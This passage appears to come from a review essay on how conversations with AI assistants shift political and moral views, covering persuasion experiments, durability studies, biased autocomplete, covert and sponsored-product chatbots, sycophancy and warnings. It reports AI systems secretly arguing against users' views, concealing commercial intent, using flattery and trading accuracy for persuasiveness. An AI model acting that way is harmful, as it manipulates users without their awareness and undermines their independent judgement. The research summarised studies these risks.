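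*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same exercise to find out why people preferred some answers. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. On universal basic income, for example, they wanted evidence from pilot schemes and arguments on both sides. In a follow-up with 982 people, the answer that better met the criteria matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. OpenAI released the criteria as a tool for studying models rather than as rules its models must follow.

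### How DeliberationBench works

A company could also test whether its assistant influences people in the way a deliberation would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is such a test, based on the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and survey them again.

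Hewitt and his co-authors chose this standard because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants also learn facts and meet opponents, so if they change their minds, they probably do so for reasons they can endorse.

The researchers took results from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. These covered 65 proposals on tax, benefits, voting, climate policy and chatbots. For each proposal, they calculated how far average support had moved during the poll. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. For each proposal, the researchers compared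 the shift after AI conversations with the shift in the polls.

The two sets of shifts were positively correlated on both the American politics questions (*p* = 0.02) and the AI questions (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no such correlation, so it came from discussing the topic itself. About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the AI questions, but these figures count movement in either direction, so the average opinion moved less.

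All six models influenced people in much the same way, which counts against the argument that competing assistants will offset one another's errors. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

The original polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but after the AI conversations the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible. A Republican in a deliberative poll has to answer a Democrat, while an assistant may tell each of them what they want to hear. The experiment did not test this explanation.

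### Whether agreement makes influence legitimate

Two sets of opinion shifts can be highly correlated despite large differences between them. Suppose a deliberative poll moves support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and an assistant moves it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, but the assistant's shift is two points higher on every proposal and in the opposite direction on the third. A regulator would need to check the size and direction of each shift separately.

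Even if an assistant changed people's views exactly as a deliberative poll would, how it changed them would still matter. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. Similarly, a defendant whose judge decided the case by tossing a coin would not have had a trial, even if a jury would have reached the same verdict. Much of a deliberative poll's legitimacy comes from participants' chance to hear objections and answer them. Someone alone with an assistant has that chance only if the assistant raises objections or the person asks for them.

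Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore treat a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate, but they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. Such training could cause value lock-in by continually pulling people towards conclusions that others reached between 2019 and 2023. The researchers already had to leave out immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll. They also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its views similarly. And the proposals concern public policy, so the results provide little evidence about how assistants affect people's views on personal obligations, such as what a sister owes her brother.

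### Small, slow and dependent on a sponsor

If organisers choose a panel of 100 people at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having nobody on it. Organisers can reserve places for minorities, but then someone has to choose which minorities get them.

Panels are also slow. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default manner four times in less than eight weeks in early 2026, while Ireland took eighteen months over one question. A panel could not approve every update, but it could set standing rules, such as how much notice the public gets and which changes a company must first test on volunteers.

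Whoever commissions a panel usually chooses its question. The New Atlantis essay quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that power lies with those who decide which alternatives people may choose between. OpenAI selected the prompts its participants saw, and Anthropic's researchers supplied 21 opening statements, though participants could add others. Neither company seems to have asked how fast assistants should change people's values.

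Boyd gives an example from an OpenAI-funded project in which 500 people described and ranked values for ChatGPT to apply. A chatbot trained on such values gave a parent sensible advice about a boy who refused his Ritalin. Boyd doubts that OpenAI would ever let it say that the school was the problem and the parent should take the boy out of it. Letting panel members set part of their own agenda would help, and so would a sponsor with no stake in the answer.

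Governments could sponsor these deliberations, but they are poorly prepared. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Weinberg argues that public bodies lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to run AI-assisted deliberation responsibly. They depend on private vendors and routinely waive their rights to audit the software. Citizens often can't tell what effect their recommendations had, if any.

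AI can make larger public consultations possible. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But it can also leave dissent out of its summaries. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them about one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary that reduces those 200 to "community impact". On a panel about AI assistants, the summary might come from a model whose defaults the members were judging.

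Weinberg wants governments to hire technical staff, set standards and fund open-source platforms, all of which will take time. A company could take a smaller step now by promising, before a panel meets, to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days. Citizens would still not have the final say, but they could see what happened to their advice.

### Deliberating as a skill

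DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* argues against judging a panel only by its recommendations. Chwalisz and colleagues compare deliberation to a muscle that weakens without use, and list seven capacities, including examining one's own values, tolerating conflict and moving from private reasoning to a shared judgement. Mill worried about the judgement of a person who lets others choose for him. A society has a further problem if few of its members have practised reaching decisions despite disagreement.

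AI can strengthen these capacities or replace them. Live translation lets two panel members who share no language argue directly with each other. But if a program drafts a member's contribution, she may not work out for herself what she thinks. Some organisers give a transcript to a language model and present its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own words. Speeding up a panel in these ways can therefore remove some of its value.

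The same loss could occur outside panels. If the woman now asks an assistant about her brother, when she would once have argued with a cousin or a priest, she may get better advice but less practice at arguing. If this happened to enough people, citizens would become worse at the kind of deliberation that could govern assistants, which is a reason to start that deliberation early.

The evidence for such a decline is thin, and Chwalisz and colleagues call for research to measure how different designs affect these capacities. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI, the second most common fear after job losses, but these fears don't show that anyone's abilities have declined.

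Citizens' panels could not reverse a general decline by themselves. If each of the 1,000 or so processes held so far had 100 members, only about 100,000 people would have taken part, while ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Chwalisz and colleagues also apply their argument to schools and workplaces, where many more people could get the practice.

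## How far conversations with AI move political and moral views

If AI assistants barely change people's minds, or change them only briefly, it hardly matters whether companies, governments, users or citizens' panels control them. Two of the five factors behind pace matter most here: how far one conversation moves a person's views, and how much of that shift lasts. Researchers have measured both in experiments with tens of thousands of people, but they have nearly always studied opinions on policies or candidates, and nearly always used a chatbot told to persuade.

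### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions, and produced 76,977 responses. People who talked with a leading model typically moved about 10 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

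A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% more. Larger models were also more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. A legal limit on how capable models may become would therefore only slightly reduce how persuasive they can be.

Post-training mattered more than model size. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were the same size and differed only in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of freely downloadable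 models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but raised the effect of commercial models by only about 0.6 points.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some on details such as age, gender and ideology. The result counts against the common fear that AI's persuasiveness comes from personal data, though months of stored personal conversations might help a model more than a short profile did.

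The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 2.3 points further than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But when the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Telling an AI model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models much less persuasive. A rule against one technique could therefore restrain one company's assistant without affecting another's.

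### Voters in three countries

People might give up a view on an obscure policy more easily than their choice of president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in another December 2025 paper, published in Nature. Before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that chatbots also strengthened people's preferences when they shared them.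 The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The team also tested the chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which divided the parties less than the presidency did, and support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Chatbots seem to have more influence where people have not already taken sides, as may be the case with many moral questions they meet for the first time.

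AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that an argument made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead through what it omits. Fact-checkers would catch an invented statistic, but they would have nothing to correct in an answer that only left out a relevant fact.

Chen, Kalla and Le directly compared how chatbots and advertisements changed views on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. These figures count people who moved into support, so they are not comparable with average movement on a 0 to 100 scale, where a small shift can be enough to move many people into support.

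### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Skilled people are a harder test for AI than advertisements, because they can listen and answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants typed messages to a partner about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether the partner was human. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade with information.

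The researchers recruited skilled human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

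| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without that limit | 13 to 14 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

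Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they argued with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

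In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. A pound is a small stake, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, so a ten-point shift in opinion is not enough to predict what a person will do.

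All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text. Someone the person already knows, such as a sister or a priest, might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

### An AI held to human speed

Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers also made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0, with a margin of uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way.

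The unrestricted AI seems to have moved people further because it gave them more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in how far people moved. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They felt less understood too, but that drop was only about half as large.

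True and false claims were about equally persuasive, so it is hard to say whether the AI was persuading people in the strict sense. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. With 37 claims in that time, one would arrive every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check while also typing replies.

This is the most useful experiment so far for anyone who wants to limit how fast assistants change people's values. It identifies a feature of assistants that changes their influence and that officials can measure by counting words and seconds, without deciding what an assistant should say about family loyalty. A rule based on those counts would also be easier to defend in an American free-speech case.

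However, the limit removed the AI's lead over the debaters and left most of its influence intact. The restricted AI still moved people by about 10 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unrestricted one, a reduction of about 30%. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so nobody knows whether a delay alone would have any effect. If shorter replies caused the whole reduction, a law that made people wait would inconvenience them without reducing the AI's influence.

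Even a rule that worked would have drawbacks. Someone who wants a recipe or code does not want to wait a minute and a half for 55 words. A company could apply the limit only to moral and political questions, but it would have to decide which questions those are. A woman who asks whether to report her brother would get a less complete answer, perhaps without the warning about her own legal position. She could ask for the missing parts later, which would restore some of the information and some of the influence.

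The experiment also tested only one conversation about one policy, with an AI that was trying to persuade. Slowing each reply would reduce the average shift per conversation and might lead people to consult assistants less. Nobody has tested whether it would also slow a change in their values over a decade.

### How much of the shift lasts

In the Science experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that a chatbot moved support for immigrants' access to college funding by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and that 0.206 points, or about 57% of the effect, remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect at both times.

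The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity. The decline is too steep to doubt, although the researchers had not registered their plan for this follow-up in advance, as they had for the main experiments.

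About 85% of the effect disappeared, but it is remarkable that any of it lasted most of a year after a quarter of an hour of typing with a stranger, since people presumably heard many other arguments in the meantime.

These figures make the formula for pace less hypothetical. Suppose half the population uses assistants, each user has one conversation like this a year, and every assistant argues for the same side. The population would move by 0.5 × 1 × 1.9, or just under one point a year. With one such conversation a month, it would move 11.4 points. The second figure is surely too high, because repeated conversations probably have less and less effect, and real assistants don't all argue for one side. Still, the twelvefold gap shows that the frequency of conversations could matter more than the choice between a quick AI and a slow one. Hackenburg and colleagues call the effect of repeated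 conversations an open question.

### Moral judgements after five minutes

The evidence so far concerns policies, candidates and a charity. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to studying values. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

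In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the person's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. In the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

Twenty-six people completed the study and had some ratings that the chatbot pushed up and others that it pushed down. Their low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and were 4.67 two weeks later. Their high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and were 6.97 two weeks later. The immediate shifts are equivalent to about 16 and 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

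In this design, regression to the mean could be mistaken for persuasion. People who give an unusually extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings would tend to drift anyway. The control scenarios couldn't reveal this drift, because their average began at 5.40, close to the middle, and would have stayed about the same either way.

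The study's overall "persuasion index" has a related fault. The researchers counted a fall in a rating from 8 to 7 as a success, scored +0.125, if it followed the persuasive chatbot, but scored the same fall −0.125 if it followed the neutral one. Ordinary drift from a high rating would therefore make the persuasive chatbot look effective and give the neutral one a negative score.

Teng and colleagues partly answer this in their supplement, where they compare high ratings with high control ratings and low ratings with low ones. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved, which is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

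The evidence at two weeks is weaker. By then the high control ratings had also fallen, although nobody had argued about them. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, since the persuaded ratings stayed steady over the same two weeks. But this comparison starts after the conversation, when the persuaded ratings had already dropped. The researchers do not report whether persuaded ratings ended up further from their original level than similar control ratings did, so some of the apparently lasting effect may be drift that would have happened anyway.

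Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size, which they report as rising from 1.576 to 2.269 for severity and from 0.735 to 1.038 for leniency. When the same people give ratings twice, one can calculate it, and the test statistic *t* that goes with it, as follows:

*d* = average change / standard deviation of the changes

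*t* = *d* × √*n*

With *n* = 26 people, a *d* of 2.269 would give a *t* of about 11.6, and the probability of so large a result by chance would be far below one in a million. The researchers report a probability of 0.008. These numbers are consistent only if the figures labelled *d* are really the standard deviations of the changes. In that case, the immediate effect in the severity condition was a *d* of 0.79, which is the average change of 1.25 divided by the standard deviation of 1.576.

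Correcting all four figures in this way gives 0.79 and then 0.65 for severity, and 0.54 and then 0.51 for leniency. After the usual correction for three comparisons, these values give probabilities close to the reported ones. In the larger group of 47 people with leniency ratings, *d* goes from 0.61 to 0.64. The effects are sizeable, but they did not grow.

The chatbot also probably did not change anyone's values. It was instructed to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressures of the situation and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who imagined that the manager had no better candidate might rate the promotion less harshly while objecting to favouritism as much as ever. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently, which also suggests a narrower change than a new moral standard. A better test would be to give participants a different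 case of favouritism two weeks later and check whether the leniency carried over.

### Attention, prior views and cost

Some researchers accept these experiments but still doubt that AI persuasion will matter much. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention at all, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Experimenters avoid the attention problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

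Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, the effects should be visible in the world. He finds no evidence of such effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security. That uncertainty also limits Tadepalli's argument, because a slow drift in values, unlike a campaign to swing an election, might leave no evidence.

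The study with the five-week follow-up put a price on attention. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind as

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their minds

For advertisements, they assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 viewings, or five cents each. In their experiment, the teacher's video raised support for a policy by about five percentage points after a month. They assumed that an advertisement seen at home would have only 1% of this effect, because people watch less attentively there, so one viewer in 2,000 would change their mind. That comes to $100 per voter persuaded. For chatbots, they assumed the full effect of five percentage points, or one voter in 20. Each conversation cost them between $2.39 and $3.68 to arrange, which comes to between $48 and $74 per voter persuaded.

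Chatbots are cheaper on these figures, but that result depends on the two assumptions about how much of the effect survives outside the experiment. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive, the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, to be cautious about advertising's effect. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would be the more expensive option.

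Their attempt to recruit people supports Simon more clearly. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who would talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent at least two messages.

Getting attention is hard for a campaign that wants to start a conversation with a stranger, but not for a company whose assistant the person already uses. The woman with the dishonest brother opens the conversation herself, wants an answer, and will probably read all of it, so OpenAI does not have to pay $2.39 to reach her. Simon's first bottleneck therefore protects people from outsiders much better than from an assistant's defaults.

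His second bottleneck, prior views, should protect people wherever they have already made up their minds. Most adults have settled party loyalties, but they may not have a settled view when they first face a dilemma about a relative's crime, and a fifteen-year-old has fewer settled views. The larger effect on Massachusetts sceptics is consistent with this. However, most of the experiments recruited adults, so they cannot show how much further a teenager would move.

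### Persuasion hidden in everyday use

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment in which participants' attention was not an obstacle. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

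Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a support-or-oppose question, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

This should lower estimates of what an owner could achieve by secretly slanting an assistant on one policy. It also fits the other evidence, since an occasional aside contains far fewer claims than a conversation devoted to the subject. But eight weeks is short compared with the years over which people form values. A shift of one percentage point every eight weeks would add up to 6.5 points in a year, though there is no evidence that the shifts would accumulate, and the decline in the other experiments suggests that much of the effect would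 fade.

An assistant's tendency to agree with users, or to treat every quarrel as a matter of personal boundaries, can also affect conversations about marriage, work, religion and money, not just one economic policy. People who never discuss the minimum wage with an assistant may still talk to it about their families every day.

Kalla's main comparison was with people who used an unmodified chatbot, so any influence that ordinary use had on both groups cancels out. If eight weeks with an ordinary assistant had moved both groups two points towards some view, the difference between them would not show it. More than a billion people use ordinary assistants, and how this affects their views is the largest gap in this research.

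A few researchers have begun to study assistants that have no instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Yousefi and Madsen (2026) on how such chatbots shape political attitudes. In the DeliberationBench experiment, people's ratings changed after they discussed a policy with a model, but each person had only one conversation. To measure value formation, researchers would need to run a trial for months or years and ask participants about their values as well as policies.

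In such a trial, researchers could pay a random half of the participants to give up assistants for six months, as the TikTok researchers asked students to give up an app. They could then ask both halves what they think they owe their relatives, strangers and the law, and repeat the questions a year later. People who agree to give up assistants may be unusual, and they would still see AI answers in search engines and get AI-written messages from friends. Another design would let everyone keep an assistant but randomly vary its defaults, such as how readily it agrees with users. This would be easier to run, but it would measure the effect of a particular default, not of assistants in general.

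Either trial would have to be large. Suppose answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point between two equal groups. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people they need in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800

Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce the number of people needed from 9,800 per group to about 3,500, if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. University researchers have already recruited more people than that for single conversations, though keeping them for a year would be much harder and more expensive. For a trial of defaults with 9,800 people in each group, OpenAI would need the consent of about one in 60,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

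## Whether people notice the influence and can resist it

Customers and individual users can control an assistant's influence only if they can tell when it is changing their views and can resist it. A woman who doesn't realise that her assistant keeps steering her towards reporting her brother has no reason to switch assistants or look for a different setting. Researchers have tested whether people notice such steering and whether they can resist it after a warning, and the results conflict.

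### Autocomplete with an opinion

The most discouraging evidence comes from writing tools. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch had more than 1,500 people write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that completed their sentences with a bias for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those who used it were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and were also more likely to say they held the same opinion.

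Jakesch later joined Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and others in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, roughly the same shift as an openly persuasive conversation produces.

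Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their views shifted too, so rejecting the suggestions is apparently not enough to prevent the influence.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's views did not change.

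Few participants noticed the AI's influence. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in people's views, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

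Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined why writers miss the influence. The researchers replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then spent their effort judging the AI's idea when they might have been looking for one of their own. Topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted. Writers still felt in full control because they could edit every word.

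Autocomplete can also influence people in ways many would welcome. In an experiment described in the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?*, evaluators offered a candidate named Jennifer a lower salary than one named John. The gap largely disappeared when a writing assistant suggested words about her analytical ability and confidence. The tool changed the evaluators' wording without giving them an argument about fairness, so a strict rule against hidden influence would forbid it.

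### A warning that worked

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports a much more hopeful result. The researchers had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other.

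Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Participants' general trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

The true reduction may not be close to half. The warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 raw points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. That fraction isn't exact either, because the averages weight the two experiments differently. The warning may also have worked better than these figures imply, because the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting view. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore be regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. Orchinik and Rand treat only the comparison between warned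 and unwarned people as a clean measurement.

### Why the results might differ

The most obvious explanation is that co-writing differs from open argument. In a conversation, the AI's claims stay separate from the person's replies, so a wary person knows which words to distrust. In co-writing, the AI's idea becomes part of her own sentence. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may then adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it. A warning about the AI would do little to stop either, because the writer is trying to be consistent with herself.

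The warnings were also worded differently. According to Science News, one of the autocomplete team's disclaimers resembled the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Orchinik and Rand warned people about motives. A reader who expects mistakes may check the facts, but one who expects a motive may also ask what the AI has left out. However, Naaman says his team did tell people that the AI was biased. Warnings about mistakes can also work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people judged whether tissue samples showed a disease, and a warning about errors made them less likely to pick up an AI's bias. Those people could check the AI's answer by looking at the cells, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has no comparable way to check.

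A third possible explanation is what the researchers measured. Both teams asked people for their attitudes, but one group had just written an essay and the other had just had an argument. People who had written an essay had something to stay consistent with, while those who had argued had their own objections fresh in mind. People who had been warned might also have reported less change than they experienced, to avoid looking gullible.

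Choices are harder to misreport, and an experiment that measured them is some evidence against the first explanation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a title to keep. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to count as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote these books. A warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels on the books reduced the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

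In this study, people had a conversation with a chatbot and received an explicit warning. Given the uncertainty in the figures, the warning could have reduced the chatbot's advantage over the search page by up to about 12 percentage points, but halving that advantage would have taken a reduction of 19. Warnings therefore don't reliably halve the influence of a conversation.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer shoppers chose a sponsored book (41%), but fewer detected the influence. Only 15% of shoppers in this group reported any bias, compared with 22% of those who faced the unconcealed sales pitch. Most people who noticed the pitch could name a promoted book, so those who failed to identify the promotion usually hadn't suspected any bias.

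Whether people already had an opinion may explain more of these results than whether they were writing or talking. Orchinik and Rand's participants had just stated a view, and the chatbot usually argued against it. The book buyers had no favourite and wanted help finding one. Someone who sees an autocomplete suggestion before she has worked out her argument is in a similar position. If so, a warning helps people keep opinions they already hold but does much less for opinions they are still forming, which would make it least useful to the young. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since many of the autocomplete participants presumably had views on the death penalty before they started writing.

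The timing of a warning may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate program that watches a conversation and alerts the user when it detects tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics. Without the program, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards, compared with 53.7% when they were alerted at the moment of detection. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce the figure, and neither did alerts that also required a written response.

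These results are preliminary, with about 30 people in each group, but they suggest that resisting manipulation doesn't depend in any simple way on noticing it. Four-fifths of the participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the people who received the successful alerts flagged no more than the others. Participants flagged flattery, the hardest tactic to spot, 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time.

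### An experiment that would decide

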